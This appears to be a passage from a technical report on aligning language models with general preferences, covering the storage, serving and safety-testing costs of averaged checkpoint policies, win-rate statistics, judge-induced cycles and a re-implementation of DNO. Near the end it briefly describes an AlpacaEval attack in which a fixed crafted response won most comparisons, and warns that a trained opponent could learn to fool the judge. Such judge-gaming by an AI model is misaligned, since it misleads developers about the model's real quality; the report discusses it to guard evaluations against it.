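The moving average and the distilled model take little compute to score because each is a single network, but neither is exactly the average policy. A moving average also requires a second copy of the parameters during training. That copy needs four bytes per parameter (32 GB for 8 billion parameters, 280 GB for 70 billion), because at a decay rate such as 0.999 most updates are too small to change a two-byte number. It can stay in the host machine's ordinary memory.

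Checkpoints for resuming training are larger than those in the table, typically 14 bytes per parameter with the Adam optimiser. An average policy needs only the weights, so deleting the rest saves six sevenths of the space.

### When averaging needs every past model

In games small enough to write out as tables, averaging policies takes little computation and only one extra table, which the program updates in place. *Efficient Last-Iterate Convergence in Regret Minimization via Adaptive Reward Transformation* (2025) nevertheless describes having to compute and store the average at every step as a drawback. Updating a network's parameters in the same way averages the weights rather than the policies, so an exact average policy requires keeping the separate checkpoints.

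Mixing next-token probabilities requires a forward pass through every checkpoint for every token. Each checkpoint also needs its own attention cache, which stores results so that the model doesn't have to reprocess earlier text. For Llama 3.1 8B, the cache takes about 131 kB per token, or 131 MB for a conversation of 1,000 tokens. For a single user's conversation of that length, the caches take 5.5 GB with 42 checkpoints and 115 GB with 880.

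Scoring a given response also takes T passes, one for each checkpoint. For a 500-token response and a 70-billion-parameter model, each pass takes 7 × 10¹³ operations. An accelerator that sustains 400 trillion operations a second would need 0.18 seconds for one policy and about two and a half minutes for 880. Scoring a thousand responses with all 880 would take 43 hours. The checkpoints can run one after another on the same machine, so scoring with all of them takes more time but no more memory. A developer needs the average policy's probabilities to check a distilled copy, to use the average policy as a KL reference, or to continue training from it with a policy-gradient method, but users who only receive text don't need them.

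Generating ordinary text from an averaged policy doesn't require running every past model, because drawing one checkpoint per response takes only one pass per token.

The arithmetic understates the resources a small service needs. Much of the time per token goes on reading the weights from memory, and a server normally shares each read among many simultaneous requests. Dividing 64 requests among 42 full checkpoints leaves each checkpoint with only one or two, and the hardware must read 42 sets of weights instead of one. A service large enough to run 42 copies of its model anyway can load a different checkpoint on each copy with little extra overhead. It should still choose the copy for each request at random, because sending requests to the least busy copy would give less weight to checkpoints that write long responses.

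### Three, 42 and 880 policies

The three cases below correspond to INPO's original experiments, the longest runs by Liu and colleagues, and the bound that guarantees a gap of 0.05 in the three-response game. The last two columns give the minimum number of 80 GB accelerators needed to hold all the weights at once, excluding caches.

| Policies | Disk, 8B | Disk, 70B | Accelerators, 8B | Accelerators, 70B |
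|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 48 GB | 420 GB | 1 | 6 |
| 42 | 672 GB | 5.9 TB | 9 | 74 |
| 880 | 14 TB | 123 TB | 176 | 1,540 |

Disk space is rarely the obstacle, since even 123 TB fits on five 30 TB hard drives. Accelerator memory is far scarcer, and loading checkpoints on demand is slow. At 25 GB per second, a 70-billion-parameter checkpoint takes 5.6 seconds to load before it can generate any text.

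The 880 rounds are enough for a game with three possible responses. For opponents within divergence 10 of the starting model, the bound requires 8,000 rounds, and saving a 70-billion-parameter model from each round would take 1.1 petabytes. An algorithm that needs fewer rounds reduces storage as well as training time. In the three-response game, optimistic multiplicative weights guarantees the same gap after 88 rounds, and the saved models would take up 12.3 terabytes.

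Training compute limits long runs more than storage does. Liu and colleagues report that one round for their 1.5-billion-parameter model took about five hours on eight GPUs. At that rate, 42 rounds take almost nine days and 880 take six months. The 880 checkpoints would occupy only 2.6 TB. Storage matters more when each round is a single gradient step, because a run can then produce hundreds of policies in a day.

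### The same cases with adapters

*LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) proposed adapters because deploying many separately fine-tuned copies of a 175-billion-parameter model was too expensive. An average policy has the same problem. For a d × m weight matrix, an adapter of rank r has r(d + m) parameters.

A common estimate for an adapter is 42 million parameters. *Turbo Connection* (2026) calculates from the dimensions of Llama 3.1 8B that an adapter of rank r covering all seven weight matrices has 81,920r parameters per layer. With 32 layers and rank 16, the total is 41,943,040. *L1RA* (2025) reports 41.94 million for Llama 3 8B, and *Fine-Tuning a 7B Advisor on Free-Tier GPUs* (2025) gives exactly the same total for Mistral-7B.

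The estimate is therefore right for models of about this size, but not for larger ones. The same formula gives 207 million adapter parameters for a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, which has 80 layers, each of them wider. At two bytes per parameter, the smaller model's adapter takes up 84 MB and the larger model's takes up 414 MB.

| Policies | Base model and adapters, 8B | Base model and adapters, 70B |
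|---|---|---|
| 3 | 16.3 GB | 141 GB |
| 42 | 19.5 GB | 157 GB |
| 880 | 90 GB | 504 GB |

Adapters reduce storage by a factor of about 240 for 880 policies at 70 billion parameters, but the saving depends on the rank. Zhou and colleagues trained EGPO with rank 256. At that rank, an adapter for the 8-billion-parameter model takes up 1.3 GB, and 880 of them take up 1.2 TB.

The developer also has to plan for adapters before training starts. The run should update one adapter throughout and save a copy each round. If the developer merges each round's adapter into the base model and starts a new one, every later policy depends on all the earlier adapters. If the run updates all the weights, a small adapter can't store the changes exactly.

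### Serving many adapters from one base model

Serving software for this already exists. *How Are Multi-Adapter LLM Serving Systems Evaluated?* (Kliukovkin, 2026) reviews 62 research systems and the main production engines. As of November 2026, vLLM and SGLang can load and unload adapters while running and batch requests for different adapters together. llama.cpp allows a different adapter to be set for each request but does not batch requests that use different adapters.

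Keeping the adapters separate from the base model adds about 0.5% to the arithmetic per token for a model with 8 billion parameters. The slowdown can be larger, because the server must fetch different adapters for different requests in the same batch. Merging an adapter into the weights removes the extra work, but the merged copy serves only one policy.

Forty-two adapters is an ordinary number to serve. *LoRA Land* (2024) describes serving 25 fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter models from a single A100 GPU, and *S-LoRA* (2023) reports serving thousands of adapters from one machine. In Kliukovkin's review, the median system used 20 adapters in its main experiment, and ten systems handled at least 1,000 in some test. Serving a mixture of 880 adapters is therefore feasible but less well tested.

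Published speeds are a poor guide to how much slower such a mixture would run. Kliukovkin found that the baseline called "vLLM" had at least five different configurations across 27 papers, and reported throughput gains over it ranged from a few per cent to a factor of 57.9. A developer would have to measure the slowdown on their own hardware.

Caching adapters is also less effective for an average policy. Serving systems often keep recently used adapters in accelerator memory because, in most services, a few adapters receive most of the requests. A uniform mixture draws every adapter equally often, so if k of the T adapters are in memory, the one needed for a fresh draw is there with probability k/T, whichever adapters the server keeps. In *Compress then Serve* (2024), the vLLM baseline kept 28 adapters on the GPU while serving 1,024. With a uniform mixture of 880, keeping 28 in memory would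 cover only about 3% of draws.

The random draw doesn't depend on the prompt, so the server can avoid most of the resulting delay by drawing in advance and loading each adapter before the request arrives. An 84 MB adapter takes about three milliseconds to load at 25 GB per second. *Compress then Serve* also describes compressing the adapters jointly so that more of them fit in memory, but this changes the policies slightly, so the mixture is no longer exact.

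*MinT* (2026) comes closest to the infrastructure an average policy needs. It stores successive policies from reinforcement learning as adapters on a shared base model. Its catalogue holds a million adapters, but it loads only those in use into memory. According to Kliukovkin, its serving tests kept 64 adapters ready.

Drawing a new policy for each reply in a conversation requires extra computation, even with adapters. An attention cache computed with one adapter is generally invalid for another, so the server must reprocess the whole conversation every time. If each of ten turns adds 500 tokens, the server processes 27,500 tokens instead of 5,000. Kliukovkin lists several systems that share caches between adapters, but nearly all either give approximate results or require specially trained adapters. Keeping one policy for the whole conversation avoids the problem, but it matches the guarantee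 only if annotators judged whole conversations.

### The one-off cost of distillation

Distillation requires extra compute during training instead of extra resources during serving. A training step takes about 6P operations per token, three times as many as a forward pass. Training on 100,000 responses of 500 tokens each takes about 15 accelerator-hours at 70 billion parameters and under two hours at 8 billion, assuming the same 400 trillion operations a second. Real runs are less efficient, but they still use little compute compared with a long preference-training run.

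If the developer kept the responses from each round, the dataset in this example would take up about 200 MB, compared with 123 TB for 880 full checkpoints. The amount of data needed to make the copy accurate enough is much less certain.

### What last-iterate methods cost

Methods that make the last policy converge have no extra serving cost, but most of them make training more expensive.

A KL penalty requires a reference model, which adds 16 GB or 140 GB if it stays in accelerator memory. Full training with Adam already uses about 16 bytes per parameter for weights, gradients and optimiser state, so the reference adds roughly an eighth to that. Adapters make the addition smaller, because the base model with its adapter switched off can serve as a fixed reference, and a moving reference needs only one more adapter. Methods such as INPO, which train on pairs sampled at the start of the round,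 can also compute the reference's probabilities for those pairs once and then unload it.

Extragradient's trial step doubles the work of each round, which Zhou and colleagues list as a limitation of EGPO. The method therefore saves compute only if it more than halves the number of rounds. Optimistic updates avoid the extra comparisons that the trial step requires, which matters more when people supply the labels.

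Nested optimisation can be slower still. Chen and colleagues measured a three- to tenfold difference in running time, which is unsurprising given that each update took up to ten inner steps. But their neural policy had layers only ten units wide, and the algorithms could read the win rates from a table.

With a language model, generating and judging responses also takes time, which can reverse the comparison. Suppose this takes 20 units of time per round and each gradient step takes one. A round with ten inner steps then takes 30 units and a round with one step takes 21, so the nested method takes only about 1.4 times as long per round. But if the single step moves the network just a tenth as far, the single-step method needs ten rounds, or 210 units, to catch up. The nested method would then be seven times faster because it reuses each batch of responses.

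### Safety testing and inconsistent behaviour

A mixture of checkpoints doesn't always need more safety tests than a single model. For either one, a developer who sees no failures in 300 responses can be 95% confident that the failure rate on the kinds of prompt tested is below 1%, as long as each response from the mixture comes from a freshly drawn checkpoint.

Such a test can miss a checkpoint that fails often, because each checkpoint contributes only one response in T. This matters when one checkpoint handles a whole conversation or a long task, since its failures then occur together. Applying the same test to every checkpoint takes 12,600 responses for 42 policies and 264,000 for 880. Experts who search for weaknesses by hand would also have to test each policy separately. The early checkpoints need extra attention if the run was meant to make the model safer, because a uniform average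 gives them as much weight as the later ones.

Removing a bad checkpoint from an average of T policies and sharing its weight equally among the others changes the response probabilities by at most 1/T in total variation, so the duality gap rises by at most 2/T. This bound is 0.048 for 42 policies and 0.002 for 880.

Inconsistent behaviour is harder to deal with. Any model that samples its responses, including a last policy that has converged to a mixed equilibrium, can answer the same question differently twice. A mixture of checkpoints can also change its tone, length or willingness to answer from one reply to the next. Support staff can't explain or reproduce the reply behind a complaint unless the server has logged which checkpoint wrote it. Explaining that the variation is deliberate may not satisfy a user who was refused help that another user received.

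Developers who publish their weights would also have to release every checkpoint, and anyone who downloaded them could always use the one they preferred instead of drawing at random. A distilled model avoids this and gives safety testers only one network to examine.

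## Testing and choosing the policy to release

A developer cannot compute the duality gap of a language model, because that would mean checking every possible response. They can only test the candidate against particular opponents, and each opponent that beats it gives a lower bound on the gap. If an opponent wins 60% of the time, the gap is at least 2 × 0.60 − 1 = 0.20. The easiest opponents to obtain are the checkpoints the run has already saved. The developer can get stronger ones by training a new model to beat the candidate.

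### Playing checkpoints against each other

In a checkpoint tournament, every pair of saved checkpoints answers the same prompts, and a judge picks the better response to each prompt. The table shows the results for four checkpoints from the sixty-round run of the three-response game. Each entry is the win rate of the row's checkpoint against the column's.

| | Round 10 | Round 20 | Round 30 | Round 40 |
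|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round 10 | 50% | 42% | 55% | 56% |
| Round 20 | 58% | 50% | 41% | 54% |
| Round 30 | 45% | 59% | 50% | 40% |
| Round 40 | 44% | 46% | 60% | 50% |

Each checkpoint beats the previous one, but rounds 10, 20 and 30 form a cycle, and round 40 loses to rounds 10 and 20. The table needs both close and distant pairs of checkpoints because the developer doesn't know the cycle's length in advance.

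A real language model may cycle at different speeds on different prompts. Averaged over prompts, it would still beat recent checkpoints, but its wins and losses against distant ones could cancel out to a win rate of about 50%. Separate win-rate tables for different types of prompt make such cycles easier to find.

*ShuttleArena* (2026) presents a table of this kind for agents that learned a simulated game of badminton through self-play. Later checkpoints usually beat earlier ones. The developers also fitted a Bradley-Terry rating to the results, which is a convenient summary but hides cycles.

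Fan, Ye and Lin (2026), in *DARC*, reproduced R-Zero, a method in which one model writes questions and another learns to answer them. They tested question-writing models from different rounds against answering models from different rounds. The questions became harder in the third round, easier for every answering model in the fourth, and harder again in the fifth. Training was unstable, but these changes are not evidence of a cycle, because questions that become easier for every model still fit a single scale of difficulty.

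### How many comparisons a win rate needs

For a true win rate w and n independent comparisons, the standard error is √(w(1 − w)/n). With 800 comparisons and a win rate near one half, this is 1.8 percentage points, which gives a 95% margin of error of about 3.5 points.

The error is larger when the developer tests two models separately against the same baseline and compares their scores. The difference has a standard error of 2.5 points, so a lead of one or two points is little evidence that one model is better. A two-point lead reaches two standard errors only with about 5,000 comparisons per model, and a one-point lead only with about 20,000. Comparing the two models directly with each other, or analysing their scores prompt by prompt, requires fewer comparisons.

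Chance can also produce cycles. Three equally good checkpoints compared in pairs have eight equally likely patterns of wins and losses, two of which are cycles. Eight equally good checkpoints form 56 groups of three, of which about 14 would appear to cycle. A cycle is therefore convincing only if each win in it is well outside the margin of error and recurs on new prompts.

Choosing the checkpoint with the highest measured win rate creates another bias. Among ten equally good checkpoints with independent errors of 1.8 points, that win rate is on average 2.7 points too high. The developer should select the checkpoint on one set of prompts and measure its win rate on another. Even then, the margin of error doesn't include variation between training runs.

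### Cycles that come from the judge

Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested two automatic judges on responses from several groups of three models. GPT-4-Turbo's preferences formed a cycle on 4% to 8% of prompts, and GPT-3.5-Turbo's on 21% to 23%. GPT-4-Turbo's cycles were most common when the three models were similar in quality, as neighbouring checkpoints usually are.

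Position bias, a judge's tendency to favour a response because it comes first or second, explains part of this. Xu and colleagues reduced it by showing the judge each pair in both orders and averaging the results. They then found no cycles in the overall win rates among 20 models, whereas assigning the order at random produced a few. Asking the judge to reason step by step reduced position bias but made cyclic preferences more common.

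A cycle in the judge's preferences matters if the same judge supplied the training labels, because the cycle is then part of the game the policy is learning to play. But it may not reflect what users prefer. The rate of cyclic judgments in *LFQA-HP-1M* differed threefold between judges, so a developer who finds a cycle should repeat those comparisons with a different judge or with people.

### Replacing a long average with a few weighted checkpoints

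Suppose that *a*, *b* and *c* are three checkpoints with the same win rates as the three responses had. None of them is safe to release alone, because each loses at least 80% of the time to one of the others. Solving the game gives the same weights as before, 4/11, 3/11 and 4/11. A server that draws a checkpoint with these probabilities for each response wins half the time against each of the three.

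In any three-way cycle, each checkpoint's weight is proportional to the margin between the other two. This rule also gives the equilibrium that *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause, 2025) derives for a cycle created by three groups of annotators. For larger tables, the developer can use the linear programme that Hosseini and colleagues apply to candidate responses. The programme finds the mixture with the highest minimum win rate against the checkpoints in the table.

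For rounds 10, 20 and 30 of the sixty-round run, the rule gives weights of 42%, 23% and 35%. The resulting mixture, (0.36, 0.27, 0.36), is the equilibrium of the full game. Three weighted checkpoints therefore do better than the uniform average of sixty policies, which has a gap of 0.06.

The match is exact because the game has only three responses and the equilibrium lies between the three checkpoints. A language model has far more responses, and the weighted mixture is guaranteed to win at least half the time only against the checkpoints in the table and mixtures of them. An opponent that behaves differently may still beat it.

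Sampling error also affects the weights. If every win rate in the table is within ε of its true value, no checkpoint in it beats the mixture more than ½ + ε of the time. In the example, underestimating round 10's 55% win rate over round 30 by one standard error would produce a mixture with a gap of about 0.03.

### Training a new opponent

In *Approximate Exploitability*, Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020) search for stronger opponents by freezing the candidate and training a new model to beat it. The new model's reward, its win rate against the candidate, is fixed, so the developer can lower the learning rate and use the last policy without averaging. If the candidate is a mixture, every comparison needs a fresh draw from it.

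In two small games where the highest possible score was known exactly, neural network opponents achieved between 86% and 97% of it. The method also worked in Go against a candidate that had beaten two established programs in every game. The new opponent learned to exploit a weakness in how the candidate handled scoring at the end of the game.

A failed search is much weaker evidence than a successful one. In chess, the opponent learned to beat a candidate trained for 50,000 steps, but not versions trained for 100,000 or more. Timbers and colleagues think the opponent never won a game against these versions and so had nothing to learn from.

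Starting the opponent from the candidate's own weights should help, because the opponent then wins about half the time from the beginning. *Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search* (2020) describes this approach for a seven-player board game. The candidate was a network trained to imitate a stronger program that searched ahead before each move. The opponent scored at least 42%, while equally strong players would average 14%. The original program was almost certainly harder to exploit than the network, which is a reason to test a distilled average policy separately from the mixture it imitates.

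*Mean-Field Diffuser* (2026) describes training three opponents with different starting points and methods, then using the highest score. This tightens the lower bound, but the highest of several noisy scores tends to be an overestimate, so the developer should test the highest-scoring opponent again on new prompts.

An equilibrium policy is a poor substitute for a trained opponent because it avoids losing but is not designed to exploit mistakes. Against a weak agent in Leduc poker, a program very close to equilibrium won only 30% of what a perfect exploiter could have won.

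### Comparing the last, best and averaged candidates

A fair comparison includes the last checkpoint, the checkpoint that did best on validation prompts, any weight-averaged model, and the average policy or a weighted mixture of policies. Each candidate needs the same judge, prompts and decoding settings, and opponents with the same amount of training.

Every trained opponent should then play every candidate, not just the one it trained against. A mixture may be harder to learn against, so the opponent trained against it could score poorly because it learned too little. The comparison should use the highest win rate any opponent achieves against each candidate.

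In the sixty-round run, a perfect opponent would beat the last policy nearly 80% of the time but the uniform average only 53% of the time. A few hundred comparisons would reveal the last policy's weakness, but distinguishing 53% from 50% at two standard errors takes about 1,100.

### Why a benchmark does not measure the duality gap

Most benchmarks compare every model with one fixed opponent, and the choice of opponent can change the ranking. In the three-response game, a policy that always plays *c* scores 90% against an opponent that always plays *b*, but only 20% against one that always plays *a*. The equilibrium scores 50% against both. The duality gap does not depend on the benchmark's opponent, and is 0.60 for always playing *c* and zero for the equilibrium.

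Xu and colleagues found a similar sensitivity when they ranked their 20 models against each model in turn. Only 20% of the models kept the same rank throughout, though many of the changes may have been between closely matched models.

A high win rate against a benchmark opponent is better evidence about the opponent's gap than about the candidate's. If a candidate wins 90% of the time, the opponent's gap is at least 0.80, but the candidate's own gap could have any value. If the candidate wins only 45% of the time, its own gap is at least 0.10, because the opponent wins 55%.

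Fixed-opponent benchmarks also cannot show the benefit of averaging, because the best checkpoint always scores at least as well as a mixture.

### Direct Nash Optimization in practice

*Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (Tsai, Nanda and colleagues, November 2026) presents an independent re-implementation of DNO. The theoretical algorithm returns a uniform mixture, while the practical version runs for three rounds and keeps one selected checkpoint.

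In each round, the model wrote five responses per prompt and GPT-4o supplied a sixth. GPT-4o then scored all six, and the model trained with the DPO loss on pairs of responses whose scores were far enough apart. The table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B on AlpacaEval's 805 prompts. The length-controlled win rate uses a regression to adjust for differences in response length.

| Checkpoint | Length-controlled win rate against GPT-4o | Raw win rate against GPT-4o | Mean length (characters) |
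|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 31.7% | 35.5% | 2,237 |
| Round 1 | 39.0% | 43.0% | 3,281 |
| Round 2 | 41.6% | 44.7% | 3,626 |
| Round 3 | 45.3% | 48.3% | 3,786 |

The raw gain of almost 13 points is far larger than the sampling error. But GPT-4o was the teacher, the judge and the opponent, so part of the gain may come from writing more like GPT-4o. When Llama 3.1 70B scored the training responses instead, the model kept 62% of the length-controlled gain, though GPT-4o was still the judge. Tsai and colleagues also cite an attack on AlpacaEval in which a model that always gave the same specially written response achieved a length-controlled win rate of 86.5%. An opponent trained to beat a candidate could learn to fool the judge in a similar way, so its wins also need checking with a second judge.

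Every result comes from a single training run. A second run of the full procedure, in a slightly different configuration, ended with a raw win rate of 41.8% instead of 48.3%. This difference is much larger than most differences between preference methods in published comparisons.

The experiment doesn't test the theory's guarantee, because Tsai and colleagues did not evaluate the mixture, but the mixture's raw win rate can be calculated from the table. After three rounds, the theoretical algorithm would mix the starting model with the checkpoints from rounds 1 and 2, giving an average win rate of 41.1%. The selected checkpoint scores seven points higher, but this comparison doesn't measure which of the two is harder to exploit.

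A tournament among the starting model and the three checkpoints would have been a useful first test. Comparing all six pairs in both orders would have taken 9,660 calls to the judge, compared with about 126,000 calls to GPT-4o during training.

### Telling cycling from overfitting and length growth

A falling win rate or unstable training can have several causes. In the same re-implementation's Mistral 7B run, responses grew from 1,375 to 7,506 characters over three rounds. The model's raw win rate against GPT-4o rose from 13.5% to 18.5% in the last round, while its win rate against an older GPT-4 model fell from 40.2% to 37.9%. The fall is within the sampling error, and opposite trends against two opponents are not enough to establish a cycle.

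The table lists the results that each cause would typically produce.

| Test | Cycling | Overfitting | Length growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late checkpoint against recent ones | wins | wins with the training judge, but not with a new judge or new prompts | wins, but the lead shrinks when responses are equally long |
| Late checkpoint against much older ones | loses to some that its recent predecessors beat | loses to the best earlier checkpoints with a new judge | wins unless the comparison controls for length |
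| Earlier styles or types of answer | return | usually do not return | do not return, and length keeps rising |
| Best trained opponent's win rate against a mixture of checkpoints | well below the average of its checkpoints' figures | close to that average | close to that average |

These problems can occur together. Matching responses by length and repeating the tournament with a new judge on new prompts removes much of the effect of the two causes other than cycling. If a late checkpoint still beats its recent predecessors but loses to older checkpoints that those predecessors beat, cycling is the most likely explanation.
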